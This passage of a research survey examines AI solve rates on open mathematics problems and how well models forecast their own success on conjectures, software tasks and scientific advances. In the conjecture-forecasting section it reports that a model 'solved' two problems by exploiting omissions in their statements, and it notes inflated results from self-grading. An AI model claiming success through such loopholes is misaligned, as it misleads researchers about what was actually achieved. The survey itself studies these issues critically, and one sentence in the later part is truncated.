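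The repeats also strengthen the comparison between models. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed on both. Without the repeats, two successes against none on 68 problems could easily be luck.

Others were working on the same list of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that by 29 October 2026 somebody had solved 17 of the 68 (25%), with or without AI. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October. The historical rate for famous conjectures, about 1% a year, would predict 0.1 solutions in two months. The 25% is not a solve rate for any particular system, because nobody counted the failed attempts made elsewhere.

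### OpenAI's August and October releases

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, found by an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, no one had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. As Willison (2026) pointed out the same day, the announcement omitted the number of problems attempted. OpenAI put the token cost at roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI's wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each.

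The only available figure for the number of problems attempted is a rumour. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon a mathematics blog's report that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems". Ten solved out of 500 would be a rate of about 2%. The number solved is also uncertain, because OpenAI described the ten as a selection of results and may have solved others that it did not publish.

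On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) cites the repository's statement that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the results were full solutions, another 27% solved special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The solve rate therefore depends on whether one counts special cases and whether one requires a complete Lean proof.

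| What counts as a success | Number (approximate) | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The rate in the first row is close to that in the test of self-forecasts described in the next section, where a frontier model resolved 9 of 87 open conjectures. The third row's rate best matches the usual meaning of "solved". Errors in the proofs barely affect either rate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, and removing the 3 withdrawn results lowers either rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

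A subtler difficulty is that the numerator counts families while the denominator counts problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists part of the catalogue, including one family that covers two conjectures, Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger. If OpenAI posed these as separate problems, counting families slightly understates the rate. Counting families can also overstate the rate, because a family may settle only part of a question. For example, one family shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Bloom's list splits the question of how many colours are needed into three conjectures, that the minimum is five, six or seven, and the result settles only the first.

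Leech and colleagues compare the 372 of 4,000 (9.3%) with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they don't say what the 45% was a share of. An easier list of problems, a larger budget or a looser definition of success could each explain why that rate is about five times as high. The 45% can't be used as a base rate without knowing which problems were attempted.

They also report that the results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18% of the list, or more if OpenAI did not pose all 500. The 90 may include special cases as well as full solutions, so the 18% should be compared with 9.3%, not 5.9%. The success rate was higher on these prominent problems than on the other 3,500 or so, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps the AI systems ranked problems partly by how well developed the surrounding theory was,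 which would also have helped the model that solved them.

### The budget behind the 9%

The average result in the October release used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this compute cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The result on the zero-free region for the Riemann zeta function was one of two produced outside the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more compute.

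These averages cover only successful attempts, and failed ones may well cost more. In the Erdős run, GPT-6 Astra stopped after $218 and $247 on the two problems it solved, while its failed attempts ran to the limit. If each of the 4,000 attempts had cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI would have spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per family of results, but the true figure is probably higher.

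The same model also produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which cost an estimated $10 million or more, at least 10,000 times as much as an average October result. The 6% to 9% is therefore the solve rate for cheap attempts. Nobody has spent $10 million on each of a few hundred problems, so the solve rate at that price is unknown.

### When a correct answer is not a solution

A study by Google researchers shows that many of a model's apparent successes can turn out not to be new results. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave a system based on Google's Gemini model 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system checked its own answers and passed on only those it rated likely to be correct, which mathematicians then graded.

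| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the system's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

The mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers and found 137 of those fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct, but only under a reading of the problem that made it trivial or that Erdős could not have intended. The remaining 13 solved the problems as intended, but 8 of these problems already had solutions in the literature, so they were not open in the sense used here. The paper suggests that most of the 13 problems had stayed on the list because they were obscure rather than hard.

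Counting every answer that the system's own checker passed would have given a solve rate of 30%, about 40 times the rate for new solutions. This is a serious problem for any test of self-forecasts that lets a model grade itself, because a model that predicted a 30% success rate would appear perfectly calibrated if its own checker passed 30% of its answers.

Requiring a Lean proof rules out flawed arguments but not misreadings, since a person or a program still has to translate the problem into Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a proof-search agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved 9 of the statements (2.5%). These belonged to 7 problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only 4 of those problems. For one of the other three, the answer depended on which definition of "density" Erdős meant. For another, the agent settled two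 of the problem's three parts, and for the last it settled only a variant. Bloom reduced the risk of misreadings in his own list by choosing or reviewing each formal statement himself.

The Lean requirement also rejects some correct mathematics. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can cite it only if somebody has already formalised it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to build up one deep theorem from first principles. A model with $300 to spend could find such an argument and run out of money before it finished formalising it.

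The 3% on Bloom's list is the chance of finding a solution and formalising it for $300, which may be well below the chance of finding one. The October release gives some idea of the gap, since its rate falls from 9.3% to 3.9% if only results with a complete Lean proof count. But part of that gap was due to delay in formalising results, as OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

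### Which problems are on the list

Language models had a 30% success rate on integer sequence conjectures with a budget of $50, while GPT-6 Astra had a 3% success rate on Bloom's list with a budget of $300. Both tests required Lean proofs. Adamczewski, who helped run both, also tried the sequence conjectures with the offline library and a more elaborate agent, two of the aids later used on Bloom's list. Neither improved the results. The difference is most likely due to the choice of problems. Bloom chose his for importance and difficulty, while the sequence conjectures are of uncertain mathematical significance, and many may never have had a serious attempt.

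The First Proof project used ten questions that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and already answered, with short proofs they had never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and at least one system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. That rate combines all four systems, and referees could accept a flawed proof subject to revisions. The main difference from open problems is that every First Proof problem was known to have a short proof. Still, some first-round problems had not looked easy beforehand. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before their contributors solved them.

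| List | Solved | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed open Erdős problems (Feng and colleagues) | 5 of 700 | 0.7% | New solutions, graded by experts |
| Formalised Erdős statements (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Lean proof |
| Bloom's selection (*FrontierMath Erdős*) | 2 of 68 | 3% | Lean proof, $300 |
| OpenAI's October problems (Leech and colleagues) | about 234 of 4,000 | 6% | Full solutions, about three hours of compute per result |
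| Integer sequences (Adamczewski) | 147 of 492 | 30% | Lean proof, $50 |
| First Proof, second round | 7 of 10 | 70% | Already solved by people, any of four systems |

Some of these rows are also hard to compare because the systems differ. The Gemini system had the lowest rate even though its list included many obscure problems, probably in part because it was run several months before most of the others. A new conjecture would be hard to place in this table. It is probably easier than the problems Bloom selected, since hardly anyone has tried it, but unlike the First Proof problems, it has not been shown to have a short proof. A starting estimate between 3% and 30% for an inexpensive attempt seems fair, and a model would need a specific reason to give 70%.

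### Matching and beating records

For algorithms and constructions, success usually means improving on the best known result, for example by finding a denser arrangement of points or a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

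They also report results for all 54 of their matrix multiplication tasks, each of which asked for a method that uses as few multiplications as possible on matrices of given sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the record in 38, beat it in 14 (26%) and fell short in 2. The four mathematicians who spent several months with the system tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

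An improvement rate of 20% to 26% is far above the 3% for Bloom's conjectures, but setting a new record is easier than resolving a conjecture. Even a small gain counts, and nobody has to prove that the new result is the best possible. The system can also score each candidate immediately and build on the better ones. Most conjectures have no such score, and an attempted proof that fails at the last step may look much like one that was never going to work.

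Some of these records, like those of many textbook algorithms, may already be optimal, so 20% understates the chance of finding an improvement where one exists. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of tasks whose answers a program can check, estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

### Why papers give no solve rate

The survey of preprints by Jin, Ke and Sui includes 510 full resolutions among 717 named open problems. It covers more problems than most of these tests, but almost any solve rate could have produced that 71%.

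Suppose that an attempt resolves its problem with probability *s*, that a successful attempt leads to a paper with probability *a*, and that an unsuccessful one does so with probability *b*. The share of problems in papers that are resolved is then

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

For this to equal 510/717, the ratio *a*/*b* only has to take the right value.

| True solve rate | How many times likelier a success is to reach a paper |
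|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 244 |

None of these ratios is absurd. Someone who asks a model about twenty conjectures in an evening and gets one proof will write about the proof and probably never mention the other nineteen conjectures. Some of the people who do mention an unsolved problem have partial progress to report, so even the recorded failures are more successful than the typical failure.

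A larger survey would not reveal the solve rate, because calculating it requires knowing how many attempts never led to a paper, and the people who made those attempts have had little reason to keep count. If ten times as many people made the same kinds of attempts next year, the number of papers would rise tenfold and the share resolved would stay at 71%.

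## A model's forecasts of its own success on open conjectures

Running a model on a fixed list of problems can also test its forecasts, if it first states how likely it is to solve each one. Khaitan and colleagues ran such a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026, on conjectures in geometric analysis. This field uses differential equations to study curved shapes, such as soap films.

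On 12 August the model listed 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. To keep it from choosing only easy targets, the researchers asked for 50 lesser-known problems and 50 of medium renown. The 50% threshold excluded the field's most famous problems. The model gave each conjecture a probability between 0.50 and 0.99.

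Until 1 September, instances of the same model worked on all 100, with web access, software for calculations and other instances as reviewers. A solution counted only if a separate instance had checked it, and each one now has a Lean proof. Some of the Lean proofs assume known geometric facts because Lean's library does not yet contain them.

### From 100 conjectures to 87

Eight of the 100 problems were no longer open when the model gave its forecasts. Researchers had published solutions to six, five of which the model had listed as open. The model had solved the other two while compiling the list. One was a conjecture that a certain weighted surface area, in which distant points count for less, is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. The model found a nine-dimensional cube whose weighted surface area is slightly more than 2.004. It gave itself a 0.99 probability of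 success on this problem after finding the counterexample.

Khaitan and colleagues removed five more statements because of their wording. Three made no clear claim that could be true or false. The model had "solved" the other two by exploiting omissions. One allowed a parameter to be zero, which made its equation true of every candidate function, so a counterexample was easy to write down. The other left out a condition that the original conjecture required.

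Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model solved 9, others settled 3 after the forecasts were made, and 75 stayed open. The 3 that others settled count as failures because the model was forecasting its own success.

| Problems counted | Number | Solved | Mean forecast | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 100 | 13 | 0.624 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Open at the time of the forecast | 92 | 11 | 0.615 | 0.347 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
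| The same, without the two exploited omissions as successes | 92 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| Open and clearly stated | 87 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.513 | 0.714 |

The audit hardly changes the result. On every version of the list, the mean forecast was about 50 percentage points above the solve rate.

### Where the error lies

The forecasts for the 87 problems add up to about 54 expected solutions. The model solved 9, or 10.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 18.5%). If the forecasts had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of 9 or fewer solutions would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. That figure is too extreme because several of the problems were related. But even if they were so closely related that the list amounted to only 20 independent problems, with 2 solved, the chance of so few solutions would be about 1 in 400,000.

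| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, but its solve rate rose with the forecast until the last band, which holds a single problem. The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 0.5 every time. Murphy's decomposition separates the error in the numbers from the value of the ranking. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between mean forecast and solve rate, weighted by the size of each band:

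$$\frac{42(0.525-0.048)^2 + 19(0.621-0.053)^2 + 17(0.724-0.176)^2 + 8(0.825-0.375)^2 + (0.900-0)^2}{87} \approx 0.267$$

Resolution comes to about 0.010, and the variance of the outcomes is 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093. Together they give

$$0.093 + 0.267 - 0.010 = 0.350$$

The remaining 0.001 comes mostly from differences between forecasts within a band. A forecaster who knew only the overall solve rate and answered 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093, so the model's score was nearly four times as bad.

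Nearly all of the calibration penalty arises because the forecasts were too high by a similar amount across the whole list. The penalty is the average squared gap, which equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap across bands. The first term is 0.513², or about 0.264, and the second is only 0.003. Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.087. A forecast of 0.85 would become 0.34, and one of 0.60 would become 0.09, both fairly close to the actual success rates in those bands. As in the ten-problem example, this correction uses outcomes that nobody knew beforehand.

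The ranking was useful but weaker than its AUROC of 0.714 may suggest. The mean forecast was 0.70 for the nine solved problems and 0.61 for the other 78. Replacing every forecast with its band's actual solve rate would have given a Brier score of 0.083, only about a tenth better than the constant forecast. The ranking may still help someone decide which problems to attempt first.

### Reductions taken for proofs

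Khaitan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence mainly to the model mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from some other statement, which may be just as hard to prove. The model forecast a 0.85 chance of success on the conjecture that the critical hyperbolic catenoid, a minimal surface, has index four. The index counts the independent ways to deform a surface so that its area shrinks. The model correctly reduced the claim to the signs of two explicit quantities but could not prove what they were. Its attempt at the only conjecture with a forecast of 0.90 also ended in a reduction, to a family of inequalities it could not prove.

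Such an attempt has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{proof}) = P(\text{reduction}) \times P(\text{remaining step} \mid \text{reduction})$$

For the catenoid, 0.85 would have been a reasonable forecast for the first factor, but as a forecast for the whole proof it implies that the remaining step was nearly certain. Numerical evidence can encourage this mistake. In some cases, calculations gave the required sign by a wide margin, but the margin shrank to zero as the parameters approached an extreme value, and a proof has to cover those values too.

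Khaitan and colleagues also blame ambiguous statements and out-of-date literature, which made some problems look closer to a solution than they were. These can explain little of the measured gap, because it did not shrink when the audit removed the known cases. Mistaken reductions are the more likely cause, but the study doesn't report how many of the 75 problems that stayed open ended in one.

The high forecasts that came true usually had a specific method behind them. One compactness argument solved two linked problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces. Another conjecture, which had a forecast of 0.85, needed only an explicit example, so little would remain to be proved once a construction worked. The model built a region from two ring-shaped traps joined by a thin channel and calculated that it had the required property.

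### How choosing the problems inflates the forecasts

The model chose its own problems, and keeping only problems with forecasts above a threshold favours forecasts that are too high. Suppose a model forecasts its success on 1,000 conjectures and has a 10% chance of solving each. It cannot tell the conjectures apart, so its forecasts differ only by random error.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
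|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 90 |
| 55% | 100 | 10 |
| Average of 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The average forecast across all 1,000 conjectures equals the actual success rate. If a researcher asks the model only for conjectures where it forecasts at least a 50% chance of success, it returns the 100 in the second row. On those, it appears overconfident by 45 percentage points, nearly as much as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.

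If the model were calibrated at every level, selecting only its forecasts above 50% would not make them too high on average. The study therefore shows that the model's forecasts above 50% were far too high, but not that it overestimates its chances on conjectures in general. Someone who asks a model which open problems it can solve will get a list selected in the same way, probably with similarly inflated forecasts. A mathematician who asks about one particular conjecture may get a less inflated forecast.

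The request may also have raised the forecasts. The model had to supply 100 conjectures, so if it really rated only 30 above 50%, it would have needed to pad the list. Of the 92 problems that were still open, 44 had forecasts between 0.50 and 0.55, which is consistent with padding.

Overconfidence on hard questions also appears when researchers choose the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within a given number of years of the actual age, and official life tables gave the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. On easier versions, they tended to be underconfident.

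Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, which psychologists have also applied to people. If confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Open conjectures are among the hardest questions anyone gives a model, so its forecasts would probably have been too high even if someone else had chosen the list.

Sampling conjectures at random would remove the selection. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* reports that, on 200 randomly drawn conjectures, models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Language models reviewed these and passed 84%, but no experts checked them, so the solve rate may be much lower. If a model forecast its success before such a run and the results were then checked in Lean, we could see how much of the 51-point gap is due to selection.

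The threshold also prevents the study from detecting excessive pessimism about the problems the model didn't choose, though it can still detect excessive optimism about the ones it did. If the model gave itself a 20% chance of solving a conjecture but would have solved it half the time, that conjecture never reached the list.

The forecasts within the list, all of which Khaitan and colleagues published, show no sign that renown made the model too cautious. Among the 46 lesser-known problems that were still open, the mean forecast was 0.65 and the model solved 8 (17%). Among the 46 of medium renown, the mean forecast was 0.58 and it solved 1 (2%). The model lowered its forecasts for the better-known problems, but by less than the difference in solve rates. Corpus pessimism would predict that forecasts fall by more than solve rates, though this comparison includes no notorious problems.

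### Nine successes and six arguments

The evidence for the ranking comes from only nine successes, five of which fall into two related groups. One group is the two magnetic problems, and the other is three problems that concerned the same type of geometric structure and shared a method. The nine solutions therefore represent about six separate arguments. AUROC on the 92 open problems falls from 0.72 to 0.59 without those five successes, and to 0.67 if each group counts as one success.

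Khaitan and colleagues made a similar check by resampling groups of related problems together, which gave a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91. That range includes 0.5, so the model's ranking could be no better than chance. The evidence that the model is overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that it can rank problems.

The study's handling of effort is another weakness. The forecasts referred to one or two focused sessions, while the original catalogue assumed several weeks of work. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how many attempts or how much computing each problem received. If the model worked longer on problems it had rated highly, their higher solve rate would partly reflect the extra work. If some problems received less than a session, the results would not fairly test their forecasts. The study also did not establish a uniform literature search for each solved problem.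 If one of the nine turned out to have an earlier solution, the number of new results would fall and the gap would widen.

The 10.3% solve rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the 68 conjectures a mathematician chose for *FrontierMath Erdős*. The model with the higher rate may have some skill at finding problems it can solve. But the models, fields and budgets differed, and the confidence intervals overlap.

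The results also come from one model in one field. Khaitan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat with any other model. The closest evidence comes from ordinary tasks, mostly in programming, which are easier to run in large numbers.

### Forecasts on tasks with known outcomes

In 2022, *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. In those tests, a model rates options it is given. Forecasting whether it will succeed at a long task is harder, because the model has to predict what it will find and what mistakes it will make.

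Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. An agent that could read the code but not run or edit it estimated the chance that another agent built on the same model would succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for similar forecasts on tasks done in a computer's terminal, such as configuring a server. The models saw only the task description.

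| Task | Model | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 51 |
| Software changes (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 35 |
| Terminal tasks, easier set (Suvarna and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
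| | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |

Every model was overconfident even on the software and terminal tasks, which nobody selected by the models' forecasts. The 51-point gap on conjectures is large but not exceptional. The AUROC on conjectures was 0.71, higher than on the software tasks, where it was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 software tasks and nine solved conjectures, though, these differences could be due to chance.

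In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same combination on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, and most ranked the tasks better than chance.

Researchers also tested whether models forecast their success more accurately after experiencing failure. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, which paid a dollar for a correct program and deducted a dollar for a wrong one. They arranged the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, and showed it the outcome of each one it accepted. After eight contracts, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and learned to decline about half the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost all of them and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were close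 to rational given their forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfident forecasts.

### Does overconfidence shrink as models improve?

On the terminal tasks, the strongest model was the least overconfident, mostly because it succeeded more often. For the easier set, the three models' forecasts were all between 77% and 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. Over 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

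A better model solves more of a fixed set of tasks, so the same optimistic forecasts become more accurate. But researchers working on open problems will give a better model harder ones, and the gap between its forecasts and its success rate may then widen again. Suvarna and colleagues found a small increase of this kind on a harder set of terminal tasks, where each model's forecasts fell by less than its success rate and the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points.

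Other comparisons gave mixed results. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell with general ability among Claude models, but saw no such trend among GPT or Llama models. In the age-at-death test, models trained to reason at length had a mean ECE of 0.04, against 0.15 for ordinary chat models. But on Barkan and colleagues' longer software tasks, reasoning models were no better than others at forecasting their own success.

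*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that models of every size kept trying to solve arithmetic puzzles that were too hard for them, even when the instructions encouraged them to admit they couldn't. Greater ability alone has not reliably made models better at forecasting their own success.

Models can also be pessimistic about their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) compared how long agents expected 222 tasks to take with how long they took. GPT-5.6 Sol, which shares its name and version number with the model in the conjecture study, overestimated the time in 83% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 63%. People usually underestimate how long tasks will take. If models were generally biased in their own favour, their time estimates would have been too short, so their overconfidence about success probably has a more specific cause.

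### Forecasts during an attempt

The evidence is inconsistent on whether a model's confidence rises or falls as it works on a problem. Most of it suggests that the change is a poor guide to whether the model will succeed, although learning more about the problem might be expected to improve its forecasts.

Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their success again after every action on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence late in the attempt in all four set-ups, though early forecasts were too high for some models and too low for others.

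Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They had a separate agent, built on the same model, forecast success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's mean forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. Confidence fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which would succeed. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and instructions. For example, Kaddour and colleagues told the judging agent to look for signs of confusion.

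Seeing a finished solution restored the confidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed completed changes to the software, its mean forecast was 61%.

 a one-line change to a library catalogue's search looked plausible, and it received 85%. A second reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed that the program would still leave the new field out of its results, and gave 25%. The change failed. This resembles the mistake behind the conjecture forecasts, where a convincing partial argument passed for a proof.

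Across all the tasks, the instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts equally for good and bad solutions, so a simple numerical correction would have worked at least as well. It lowered the other two models' forecasts more for bad solutions than for good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Forecasts can become informative at the end of an attempt. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five models through research questions that required many web searches. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to changes of direction, since an agent's confidence in one line of search does little to predict its chances once it has switched to another. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included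 at least one switch, and the average number of switches was 8.5. A long attempt at a conjecture may involve as many changes of approach, in which case a forecast made halfway through would be a poor reason to stop.

Agents also misjudge how much work remains. *BAGEN* (2026) had models estimate the budget they still needed at each stage of a task. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task, and the weaker models' estimates were more optimistic. Models often did not predict that an attempt would fail until they had used much of the budget.

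### Training a model to forecast its own success

Training can correct much of the error on familiar tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a reward based on the Brier score to train a small model to state probabilities close to the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, this cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

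The improvement may not carry over to open conjectures. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. After training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked how often they would give the same answer if asked repeatedly. A model that produces the same flawed reduction every time it attempts a conjecture would be highly consistent, so this kind of training could leave it just as confident as before.

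## Forecasts of scientific advances after the training cutoff

A self-forecast concerns one solver on one budget, but funders and research groups often need to forecast whether anyone will achieve a result by a given date. Testing such forecasts on open questions takes years, so researchers mostly use advances already published, but after the model's training cutoff. They describe an advance without naming it, ask the model whether or when it will happen, and compare the answer with the published record. General forecasting benchmarks use the same method for elections and markets.

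The test works only if the model's training data contain nothing about the advance, but stated cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When told that its knowledge ran to November, the model gave the correct date of a presidential summit held that month, though this may have been a guess. Writing questions after the fact creates a second problem, which is harder to fix. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that such questions favour events that happened and are often too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

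### How CUSP turns papers into questions

Wu and colleagues built their test suite, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific events in eight fields, dated between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The AI events come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards.

GPT-4o wrote up to five questions about each paper from its abstract. One is whether the real result will happen by a given date, and another is the same question about an altered result. GPT-4o altered results by raising a number beyond what had been achieved or adding a condition that had not been met. For example, one paper reported thin films that block electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre, and the altered question was about 75 decibels. In the other questions, the model being tested has to pick the mechanism from four options, propose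 its own method, and name the month of the advance.

A second model, Grok-3, compared the questions with the abstracts and discarded those it classified as vague or unfaithful. This left 2,755 real yes/no questions and 3,656 altered ones, so the expected answer is "no" for 57% of the total.

The results for events after each model's cutoff were as follows. Positive date errors mean that the prediction was too late.

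| Model | Training cutoff | Yes/no accuracy | Mechanism accuracy | Own proposal (0–10) | Median date error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | +13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | +10 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | +26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Jun 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | +12 |
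| Llama 3.3 | Dec 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | +4 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the mechanisms. Always answering "no" would score 57% over the whole set, and every model scored lower than that. Yes/no accuracy was close to 50% in every field.

The mechanism questions assume that the advance will happen. GPT-5.4's score of 79% therefore shows that it can often pick the most likely route to a result, but not that it can predict whether anyone will achieve it. It did much worse without options to choose from. Its proposals averaged 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked, although the grader was a language model whose scores correlated weakly with those of human graders.

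The newest of the six models, GPT-5.4, is older than GPT-6 Astra, so these figures may understate what current systems can do. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, mechanism accuracy rose by 26 points while yes/no accuracy fell by 3. Either general ability does not help models judge feasibility, or the yes/no questions measure something other than the ability to judge feasibility.

### What the yes/no questions measure

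An inability to foresee advances doesn't seem to explain why the models scored near 50%, because they did about the same on advances from before their cutoffs, which they could have read about. GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the yes/no questions correctly for events before its cutoff and 49% for later ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better on the later ones.

Wu and colleagues also gave four models unrestricted web search on 500 of the events. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 96% on the mechanism questions but only to 60% on the yes/no questions. The other three models scored between 58% and 78% on the yes/no questions. Since the models could look up what had happened, something other than a lack of foresight must be lowering these scores.

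The altered claims are probably part of the problem. One paper presented a theory of how metal catalysts interact with the oxides that support them, and found that interactions between the metal atoms dominate. The altered question added "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes, which Wu and colleagues counted as an error because the abstract doesn't mention that size. But according to the abstract, the theory covers metal nanoparticles and single atoms, so the altered claim may well be true. Grok-3 checked only that the abstract did not directly support each altered claim, not whether anyone had achieved the claimed result.

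The models also answered yes to real and altered claims at nearly the same rate. These figures cover events both before and after the cutoffs.

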